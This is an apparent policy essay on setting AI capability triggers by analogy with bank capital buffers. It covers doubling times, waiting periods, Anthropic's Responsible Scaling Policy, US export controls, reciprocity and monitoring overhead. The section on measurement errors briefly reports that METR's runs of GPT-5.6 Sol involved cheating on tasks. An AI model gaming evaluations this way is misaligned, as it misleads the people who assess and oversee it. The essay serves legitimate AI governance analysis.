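After five quarters the index has gained 40 points, twice as many as at the old pace, and the alarm has switched itself off.

Mehta's index is a plain rate of change, so it would stay high in this case. Mehta also wants safeguards to relax in calmer periods but does not define calm. If the coordinator judged calm by recent experience, it would relax the safeguards in the fifth quarter. A fixed reference rate, such as 4 points a quarter, would avoid this, although someone would have to justify the number.

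A gap from trend can also miss rapid progress, as OpenAI's perplexity figures show. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Nine months later, the loss would have been about 0.10 below the old trend, an enormous gap by the standards of the previous four years. During those years the gap would have been small, even while reasoning models such as o3 were making large gains.

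The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. On this view, part of the apparent surge was catching up from a low base. Anthropic's figures offer some support, since its loss fell only about 2.4 times as fast between April and November 2026 as it had between March 2023 and February 2025. But a model is equally capable whether it reached that level quickly or slowly, so the alarm would still have been warranted even if gw is right.

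The most important difference from credit is that being in line with the trend is no reason to think a model is safe. A rich country can safely carry more debt than a poor one, so it makes sense to compare each country's debt with its own past. But a model that can break into well-defended computer systems can do so however gradually it gained that ability. Growth in abilities matters mainly because safeguards may not keep up with it.

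A closer equivalent to the credit gap would therefore compare capability with the strength of safeguards, so that even steady progress would trigger a warning if safeguards fell behind. Pachocki's limits take a similar approach, since they depend on how well developers can monitor their models. Lorica (2026) also argues, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, that progress in monitoring deserves at least as much attention as model performance. Progress in monitoring is harder to measure, because no accepted scale exists. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes one component, a measure of how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and gives a first snapshot from inside the company. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators track the figure.

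## How much notice should an AI trigger give?

Developers should know long in advance what an AI trigger will require, but they should get little or no extra time once it fires. Some measures of AI capability now double about every three months. If developers had a year to comply, as banks do, such a measure would at that rate grow sixteenfold before the requirement took effect. The trigger would have to fire at a sixteenth of the dangerous level, and AI systems may already have passed that point.

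### Where the trigger has to sit

Suppose a measure doubles every *d* months and becomes dangerous at a level *H*. If the response takes *R* months, the trigger must fire at least *R* months before the measure reaches *H*. The measure doubles *R* ÷ *d* times in that period, so

trigger level ≤ H × 2^(−R/d)

Take the response time from the bank example: three months for data, three for a decision and twelve for notice, so *R* is 18.

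- If *d* is 9, the measure doubles twice, and the trigger must sit at a quarter of *H* or lower.
- If *d* is 6, it doubles three times, and the limit is an eighth.
- If *d* is 3, it doubles six times, and the limit is a sixty-fourth.

If the response takes three months and the doubling time *d* is also three months, the trigger could be set at half of *H*. Every extra three months of delay would halve the trigger level again. Quarterly decisions keep bank regulators reasonably up to date, but with an AI trigger, a whole doubling could pass before the next decision.

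With a low trigger, restrictions start earlier and apply to more systems that are still harmless. They also cover more companies. If all developers progress at the same rate, every rival less than *R* months behind the leader is above the trigger by the time the leader reaches *H*. With an *R* of 18, that could be most of the industry. Small fluctuations in the measure would also set off a low trigger more often, much as the lower threshold for the credit gap produced far more false alarms than the upper one.

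### How fast AI is growing

There is no single value of *d* for AI. The table shows several recent estimates, with the highest trigger level that each would allow:

| Measure | *d* in months | Trigger if *R* is 18 | Trigger if *R* is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score in AI research tasks | 14.6 | 43% of *H* | 87% |
| New AI computing capacity worldwide | 9 | 25% | 79% |
| Capacity of the largest AI data centre | 7 | 17% | 74% |
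| Task length, trend since 2019 | 6.5 | 14% | 73% |
| Task length, trend since 2023 | 4.3 | 5% | 62% |
| Compute multiplier in AI research tasks, since December 2025 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 50% |
| Task length, trend since 2024 | 2.9 | 1.4% | 49% |

Both computing figures come from Epoch AI, which estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Both figures measure hardware, which companies also use to serve customers, so neither measures what a model can do.

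The research figures come from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well a model chooses experiments. The model proposes experiments on eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs them. The compute multiplier is the computing time the best human expert needs divided by the time the model needs to reach the same score, so a model that needs half as much has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3. The final score measures how good the result is, regardless of computing time.

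Task length is METR's 50% time horizon. METR (2026) estimated that it doubled every 196.5 days overall, but every 131 days for models since 2023 and every 89 days for models since 2024. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate for the period since 2023 as 129 days after a later correction.

Jaffe and Sherburn's two measures describe the same models and runs. If both trends continued, a trigger at 1.6% of the dangerous compute multiplier would fire in the same month as one at 43% of the dangerous final score. So a low percentage doesn't show that a trigger is cautious, and designers should compare triggers by the months of warning they give.

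No one has shown at what number of chips, what multiplier or what task length serious harm becomes likely, and *H* may differ between harms such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

Suppose, for illustration, that danger began when models could complete a month of full-time work, about 160 hours. With a *d* of 3, a slow response (an *R* of 18) would need a trigger at 2.5 hours, which Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed in November 2025. A fast response (an *R* of 3) would need a trigger at 80 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so that trigger would require a test that can measure much longer tasks.

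### When the growth rate changes

If a designer gets *d* wrong, the warning grows or shrinks in proportion:

actual lead time = R × actual d ÷ assumed d

Before December 2025, the compute multiplier in TasteVal was doubling every 14 months. A regulator who used that figure with an *R* of 18 would have set the trigger at 41% of *H*. If a model had crossed the trigger just as the doubling time fell to three months, the multiplier would have reached *H* in less than four months, and protection would have arrived 14 months late.

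Growth can also slow. In 2023 new computing capacity was growing about sixfold a year, doubling every 4.6 months. A trigger based on that rate would be set at 7% of *H*. At the slower pace since 2024, it would have fired about 35 months ahead instead of 18, and developers would have had to meet the requirement for an extra 17 months.

Even the current rate is uncertain. Jaffe and Sherburn's 95% confidence interval for the three-month doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months. If *R* is 18 months, the right trigger could be anywhere from about 8% of *H* down to about 0.07%. If *R* is 3 months, the range is only 66% to 29%. A faster response therefore allows a higher trigger and makes mistakes about *d* much less serious. The estimate is also based on less than a year of progress, so an eighteen-month projection assumes that the fast trend will continue for longer than it has lasted so far.

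The growth rate may still be changing. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If *d* keeps shrinking, a formula with a constant *d* gives too little warning. For example, three doublings of six months each take 18 months, but if the first takes six months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, all three take 14.6 months.

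Some evidence also suggests that benchmarks exaggerate the pace of AI progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data on research work inside OpenAI and Google. Benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with 80% success were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted.

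The time-horizon scale itself may explain part of the apparent speed-up. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks get barely harder for AI as the time humans need to complete them rises from 2 minutes to 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Metavert puts the best models' time horizon at about 4 minutes in early 2024 and 15 to 30 minutes late that year. The trend since 2024 therefore starts in this easier range and may overstate the rate of growth on longer tasks.

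A single model's time horizon can be harder to estimate than the trend. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), METR's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human completion times could change a model's measured horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or 1.2 doublings.

Cheating can cause larger errors. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or about nineteen months of growth at the rate since 2023. The choice of how to score cheating could therefore move the trigger date by more than the eighteen-month response time.

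### Thirty days, ninety days or a year

AI policy mostly uses much shorter intervals than the buffer. A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). They include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. Under the proposal, as quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a developer would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself.

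| Interval | What has to wait | Growth if *d* is 9 | Growth if *d* is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic) | Use of a new model to improve later ones | 4% | 11% |
| 30 days (executive order) | Public release | 8% | 26% |
| 60–90 days (Amodei) | Use of a new model to improve later ones | 16–26% | 58–98% |
| 12 months (bank buffer) | The new requirement | 152% | 1,500% |

Banks can keep lending during the notice period before a higher buffer requirement takes effect, but these AI proposals delay the activity itself. Delaying a model's release can protect the public from misuse even if nobody foresaw how capable the model would be, because people outside the company cannot use it yet.

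Holds protect less against dangers that exist before release. A thief can steal a model as soon as the developer has trained it, and the 30 days of government access may begin after months of internal use. Amodei's waiting period restricts research with the new model, but the quoted rule would not by itself stop the developer from selling access to customers. Security therefore still has to be ready before the model is, which requires an early trigger.

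Each interval must also be long enough for the work it is meant to allow. METR's time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Its roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but METR often has to restart some, and people then check for cheating. A 14-day hold leaves time for one such evaluation but little to fix any problems found. In 30 days, testers could find a simple problem, wait for a fix and test again.

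Other tests take longer. A single TasteVal run can last up to five days. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a minimum testing period that starts at ten days and might rise to 90. More capable models can have problems that take longer to appear, for instance when many agents work together, tasks are long or a model has lasting memory. So the necessary testing time may grow while *d* is shrinking.

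Few public estimates exist of how long security upgrades take. OpenAI took more than eleven days to secure all its paused Astra work, and a less prepared company would probably need longer. Public defences can take even longer. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details, and users then have to install the fix. On that timetable, 30 days' access would let officials identify dangerous abilities and warn the most exposed organisations, but would be too short to fix most of the software at risk.

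The waiting period slows AI progress only modestly, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

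Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate and argues that developers need to stop. The estimates do suggest that 14 days would add little time for building protection. Which activities a rule stops may matter even more than how long it lasts. In Lifland's model, delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

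### Should the requirement bind at once?

Bank regulators raise the buffer slowly and cut it immediately. For AI, there is a good case for doing the reverse, because developers could use a notice period to act before the rule takes effect. Mehta warns that if stricter requirements follow a capability milestone, companies may race to reach it or conceal their progress.

Suppose an authority gives twelve months' notice of a safeguard that applies only to new models. With a *d* of 3, a developer could finish a model with sixteen times the measured capability just before the deadline and never have to comply. The rule could instead cover every model in use, as the Swiss buffer covered existing mortgages. That would remove much of the reward for rushing, but a developer could still use the model for research during the notice period. If it published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained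 model), nobody could take back the copies.

A rule can also encourage secrecy. annawang considered making developers wait before training the next checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training), but rejected the idea partly because developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing. The wait would also let research on better methods accumulate, so the next model might improve in a larger jump.

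In annawang's version, training continues, but the developer cannot use a checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing until the waiting period ends. The period starts when the developer files a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor, so a developer in a hurry has a reason to file early. The rule covers a whole model family once any checkpoint in it is substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait. A developer that wrongly claims an exemption faces a penalty.

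The main objection to immediate requirements is that an unprepared company cannot comply. It may have to stop valuable work, including safety research, or may be tempted to hide a test result. Small developers would suffer most, because they have fewer spare engineers and less money to prepare for a rule they may never need to follow. Mehta suggests lighter requirements for less capable systems and grants for academic and non-profit developers.

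This objection is much weaker if the authority publishes the requirements long before any trigger fires. It could specify now what security, monitoring and testing a model will need at each level, and require companies near the trigger to show that they can provide them. When the trigger fires, the developer would immediately restrict access to the model until the prepared safeguards are running. If this cut the response time from 18 months to 3, the trigger could rise from *H*/64 to *H*/2 with a *d* of 3 months. Some companies would prepare safeguards they never need, much as banks with a positive neutral buffer hold capital through quiet years, but far fewer would face restrictions on harmless models.

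Mehta recommends gradual, predictable increases, but would also allow controls to tighten immediately after a dangerous test result. These are compatible if developers can predict what each level requires but get no extra time when they reach it. Mehta also favours moving thresholds because companies find it harder to time releases around them, but they also make it harder to prepare. It would be better to fix the safeguards for each level in advance and let only the thresholds move as *d* changes.

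### What release means when capability keeps rising

Regulators are meant to release the bank buffer in a crisis, but removing safeguards from a dangerous AI system in a crisis would usually make things worse. The nearest equivalent for AI is a narrow exception for defence. In annawang's proposal, an auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint against a specific incident, such as when a newly patched model could counter a harmful one. A standards or legislative body would then have to confirm or cancel the permission.

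Mehta would also relax requirements when progress slows. Capability might rise for decades, but its pace can still vary, so a buffer that follows that pace does have a cycle.

But when growth stops, the existing models remain just as capable, so a slowdown doesn't justify weakening the security around a model that has already crossed *H*. A slower pace is a reason to shorten waiting periods, test less often or raise the trigger for the next level of safeguards. If *d* rises from 3 to 9 and *R* stays at 18, for example, the trigger can rise from a sixty-fourth of *H* to a quarter.

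Better protection can justify relaxation even while capability is rising. If software companies fix the flaws that a model can exploit, the same model can do less damage, so the dangerous level rises. Suppose improving defences double *H* every *h* months. The trigger, as a share of the current *H*, then becomes

trigger share ≤ 2^(−R × (1/d − 1/h))

With an *R* of 18 and a *d* of 3, fixed defences require a trigger at a sixty-fourth of *H*. If defences double *H* every twelve months, the trigger can be set at about a twenty-third, and if they double it every six months, at an eighth. If defences improve as fast as capability, the danger stays the same distance away. Amodei (2026) argues on similar grounds in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress, so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. However, the formula is only as accurate as the estimate of *h*, and defences are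 even harder to measure than capability.

Authorities should usually relax restrictions more slowly than they tighten them, because lifting one too early may let a developer publish weights that nobody can recall, while keeping one too long deprives users and developers of only some months of benefit. However, Mehta expects a framework that visibly relaxes in quiet periods to survive political change better than one that only tightens. Holds on individual models can provide some of that relief, since an authority can end a hold when the model has passed its tests and the safeguards are working, even if the next model faces a stricter requirement.

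## Who should decide when an AI trigger fires, and what should the default be?

Developers mostly judge for themselves whether an AI trigger has fired. In 2026 the US government also began to intervene in model releases, under rules it has not published. Some bank authorities seem to have put off buffer decisions they could have made. This suggests that if an AI safeguard's burden is small compared with the harm it prevents, it should apply by default until someone shows that it is unnecessary. Someone outside the company should decide on more burdensome measures, such as withdrawing a model, and should have to publish their reasons.

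### Automatic, discretionary and standing designs

Under an automatic trigger, a test result brings in the safeguard without any further decision. Under guided discretion, an authority starts from a published indicator, then decides and explains. Standing safeguards apply before there is any signal, much like a positive neutral rate. Each design avoids one failure in the banking record and invites another:

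| Design | Failure it avoids | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | Officials put off an unpopular measure | The rule follows a misleading indicator |
| Guided discretion | The rule follows a misleading indicator | Officials delay, or choose reasons that fit what they already wanted to do |
| Standing safeguards | A shock arrives before any protection is in place | Everyone pays through the quiet years, and the measure may become permanent |

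An automatic rule would have done harm in early 2009 by keeping Britain's buffer at its maximum when banks needed it released. That danger is smaller for AI, because a crisis is rarely a reason to remove safeguards. The greater danger for AI is that developers have more to gain from distorting a test when its result has automatic consequences.

Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, proposes emergency powers that would activate automatically when specific, predefined conditions are met. Officials could then demand data quickly and restrict operations temporarily, but they would still choose what to do. Courts would set limits on the powers, and strict transparency rules would guard against misuse.

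The right default also depends on what the safeguard costs. If *p* is the chance of serious harm without it, *L* is the loss it would prevent and *c* is its cost, the safeguard is worth having when

p > c ÷ L

Suppose the harm would cause a loss of 100. Monitoring that costs 1 is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 1%, but a pause that costs 30 needs a chance above 30%. An ambiguous test result that leaves the chance at 10% justifies monitoring but not a pause. Nobody can estimate the chance of harm (*p*) or the size of the loss (*L*) well for AI, but the example shows why a single default for all safeguards would be a mistake.

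### How Anthropic's triggers changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) was close to an automatic trigger. It committed the company to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models' capabilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. If a model triggered the tests for the next level before that level's safeguards were ready, training would stop. Staff would then check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, they had to write new tests and update the policy before training could continue.

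The policy also included a safety margin. Anthropic aimed for its tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. It would repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so a model just below the threshold at one check could reach at most about two-thirds of the dangerous level by the next.

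Anthropic dropped this margin in October 2024, after thirteen months, because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to show how large the margin should be. On its page about the policy's history (Anthropic 2026), the company also admits that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin. Unlike the Basel Committee, Anthropic had no past crises to use in choosing its thresholds.

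Version 3, released in February 2026, made a larger change. Mehta says it replaced commitments to pause with Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports, and the text of version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mostly supports this. The roadmaps set public goals for safety that are "not hard commitments". In the reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the risks of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them.

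But Mehta's summary leaves out two promises to delay, which remain in an appendix. They cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or whose contribution to research plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model and no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
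- If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies when a close rival has weak safeguards, which is when a company has most reason to hurry. Anthropic could still pause in that case, and says it would strongly consider it. It argues that if one developer pauses alone, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of AI development.

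Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, were critical of the change at first. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They came to see it more favourably, partly because the old promise was never absolute. The 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a catastrophe. The 2024 version widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

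Anthropic reportedly saw a weakness in its old triggers. Because crossing a threshold could force an expensive pause, the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. An AI developer that wants to avoid acting can influence the result because it runs and interprets the tests, whereas a bank authority must publish a large credit gap even if it doesn't act on it.

Anthropic has also revised its threshold for automated research twice since February. Since July, the threshold has not counted as crossed if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be much slower without AI tools. Suppose a capability index used to rise 10 points a year through human work alone. If human researchers now add 4 points and AI adds 6, the total is still 10 and the trigger does not fire. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, which it concedes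 is hard to define. An automatic trigger would be premature while Anthropic is still changing what the threshold measures.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on each Risk Report and on what the company then does. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must also approve a report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies already create. Outside review is required only if the trust asks for it, or if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually decide which developers must make a safety case and whether each case is good enough.

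### Acting before the threshold is certain

Despite these incentives, developers have sometimes applied stronger safeguards before they knew a model needed them. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its Level 3 protections, although it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The protections include more than 100 security controls, and filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which would slow a thief copying the model and give Anthropic more time to notice.

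Preparation made this possible. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company began putting the measures in place even though its latest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them. The burden of proof also mattered, because under the policy then in force the stronger safeguards applied unless Anthropic had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. The safeguards therefore applied when the company was uncertain, and it could remove them later if further tests showed that the model was safe.

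The evidence on biological risk shows why this default was sensible. By early 2026, Anthropic (2026) could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, because its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly. But passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, so a rule that required proof would always rely on evidence about an older model.

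In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it released the previous model. In August, OpenAI went further with Astra and paused some internal work before concluding that the model had reached the Critical level.

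Anthropic found the Level 3 safeguards manageable, although they need some extra computing power and can block harmless requests. It doubts that safeguards at higher levels will be as manageable. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. If so, a company couldn't adopt that level of security as a precaution, because it would be unable to build it.

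Another drawback of precaution is that a company acting early because it isn't sure has little evidence to show others that they must do the same. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but its own uncertainty made its public case weak.

Version 3 commits Anthropic to keep protections at least as strong as Level 3, whatever its competitors do. These protections began as a precaution for one model and are now a standing safeguard, so the company no longer has to decide again with each release whether to apply them.

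### American discretion without a published guide

The US government had no published trigger when it began to restrict models in 2026. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* sets out most of the sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities |
| 2 June | An executive order calls for a voluntary framework and disclaims any licensing requirement |
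| 12 June | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Mythos and Fable, and the public loses access |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request |
| 1 July | Anthropic's models return |
| 8 July | The news outlet Axios reports that the government has approved a broad release of GPT-5.6 |
| Early August | The administration reportedly completes its framework but does not publish it |

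Adam Conner wrote both that article and a later analysis for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…* (2026). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. The two pieces are one person's view, but the Foundation for American Innovation's earlier *What Should Be Done* (2026) also described the executive order as creating involuntary licensing in practice.

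The legal basis was weak. As Just Security explained, the administration needed existing statutory authority or a new law to require permits for new models, and the order cited neither. The Commerce Department instead used export controls, which Brennan Center (2026) describes as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. OpenAI later agreed to limit its release, and although this was formally voluntary, the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

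These interventions did avoid inaction bias, because the government acted within weeks of the Fable release and did not wait for a perfect test. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

But outsiders can't judge the American decisions. When Sweden's supervisor kept a positive buffer while the guide was at zero, anyone could see the difference and read the reasons. Nobody outside the American process could see what test result would trigger controls, whether Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same standard, or what changed before the government approved GPT-5.6. The executive order directs officials to develop a benchmark for dangerous capability. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, presents that benchmark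 as a sound basis for a mandatory system. Outsiders couldn't use an unpublished benchmark to check officials' decisions, though it may help officials make them.

The secrecy matters more because the administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary in Transformer, suggests that the government was less worried about the model than eager to punish the company. That may be wrong, but a published standard would have made it much easier to test. There may be good reasons to keep details of dangerous tests secret, but they don't apply to the capability levels that trigger action, the name of the official who decides or the way to appeal.

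The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the executive clear power to restrict models temporarily. Any restriction would require disclosure and court review, and perhaps be subject to a congressional override. This would be closer to the bank model, although a court can review a decision properly only if it knows what standard the government applied.

### What could reciprocity attach to?

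A trigger in one country is weak if developers can avoid it by working in another. Bank regulators dealt with this through reciprocity, under which a bank's home authority enforces the buffer rates set by the countries where the bank lends. The Basel Committee says this involves no transfer of power, because each authority still supervises its own banks.

Regulators have to match another country's buffer rate only up to 2.5%. If Britain set a rate of 3%, a British bank would need £30 million of equity for every £1 billion of risk-weighted loans there, but Germany's regulator would have to require only £25 million from a German bank with the same loans. If a country publishes no buffer rate, a foreign bank's home regulator can set one for the bank's loans there.

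The committee did not want fear of losing business to foreign banks to hold authorities back. Anthropic's policy responds to a similar fear, and its promise to match competitors' safeguards is a private attempt at reciprocity. But if two developers each promise strong protections only once the other has them, both can keep their promises by doing nothing. Under the bank rule, by contrast, the borrower's country sets the rate first and the others must follow.

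For AI, requirements are easiest to attach to market access. A government could require every model offered to its residents to have certain safeguards, wherever the developer trained it. The EU's AI Act already places duties on the most powerful general-purpose models. But Mehta notes that the Act largely doesn't cover tools that a company uses only internally, with no plan to sell them.

The comparison with lending fails here. If British borrowers default, the losses fall on the banks that lent to them, so a rule that covers every British loan covers the source of the danger. But an AI model can endanger Britain even if it has no British customers. A developer could train it abroad and use it only for research, and a thief could then steal it and use it to attack British hospitals. A developer can also keep its model but stay out of a market, as it will if compliance costs 15 and sales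 there would bring in 10.

Published weights are even harder to control. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish, so export controls work only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is one candidate, since a foreign developer may depend on imported chips or rented data centres. Mehta would include key computing providers in the rules and link access with export controls. This could slow a large training run abroad, but it wouldn't let the government inspect the resulting model or stop a country that makes its own chips.

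A full equivalent of bank reciprocity would need each government to enforce the others' triggers on its own developers, including for models that never leave the company. Countries might join because membership could reduce security costs. Anthropic assumes in its recommendations that companies inside a credible shared regime need not protect their models against each other. Mehta thinks that agreement among the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would do a lot to deter developers from moving to places with weak rules. Reciprocity was easier in banking because supervisors already inspected their own banks' loans, while most governments have no similar access to training runs.

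### There is no lender of last resort

A bank buffer does not have to work perfectly, because if it fails, the central bank can lend to banks that have run short of cash and the government can put in new capital. Mehta concedes that nothing comparable exists for a misaligned AI system that has spread. The proposal therefore risks taking "the appearance of rigour" from banking without the institutions that made the ratios useful.

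That is somewhat too pessimistic about models that run only on a developer's servers. The events of June showed that a company can withdraw such a model quickly, and Chatham House recommends building in shutdown switches for this purpose. But a shutdown doesn't undo harm already done or affect stolen or published copies.

A borrowed ratio could even make matters worse if people trusted it too much. Suppose careful officials would recognise 60% of dangerous situations without any index, and that an index independently catches 37%. If the officials remain as careful as before, together they catch

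1 − (1 − 0.60) × (1 − 0.37) = 75%

If the index makes the officials complacent and their own rate falls to 30%, the total drops to 56%, less than they achieved without it. In this example, the index helps only if their own rate stays above about 37%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how an informative measure can still reduce safety.

Mehta replies that the lack of a backstop makes advance protection more important. That is right, but it is a stronger argument for safeguards than for ratios. A standing requirement to secure a powerful model doesn't depend on an untested index, so it avoids most of the problem of false assurance. It can still create some false assurance if people assume the security works because the rules require it.

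### The cost of caution and the abuse of power

Without a backstop, almost any restriction can seem justified, because its supporters can always point to an irreversible catastrophe. But standing safeguards use a lot of resources when they apply to everything. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds a 20% overhead, so a developer with a fixed supply of computing power would have to give up a sixth of its work to monitor the rest. That may be worthwhile for the most dangerous models but not for the others. Mehta also warns that heavy rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, or push work underground.

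The authority can be a threat. A coordinator with power over every leading developer could use safety reports to spy on their capabilities, force them to help intelligence services or punish companies that lose political favour. A government could also take over a voluntary reporting system and make it compulsory. Mehta wants the law to limit what the coordinator may do with the data, and to keep model weights and users' data out of the reports. The plan also includes an oversight board and court review, and the coordinator's powers would expire unless legislators renewed them.

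Expiry dates make inaction a problem again, because protection lapses if legislators do nothing, much as the American bank buffer lapses after twelve months. For AI, a reasonable compromise would be to let restrictions on a named model expire quickly and keep basic security requirements for all powerful models in ordinary law. A general requirement imposes financial costs on more companies, but it is harder to use against any one of them. The export controls of June 2026, by contrast, applied to the models of one company, which was already fighting the government in court.
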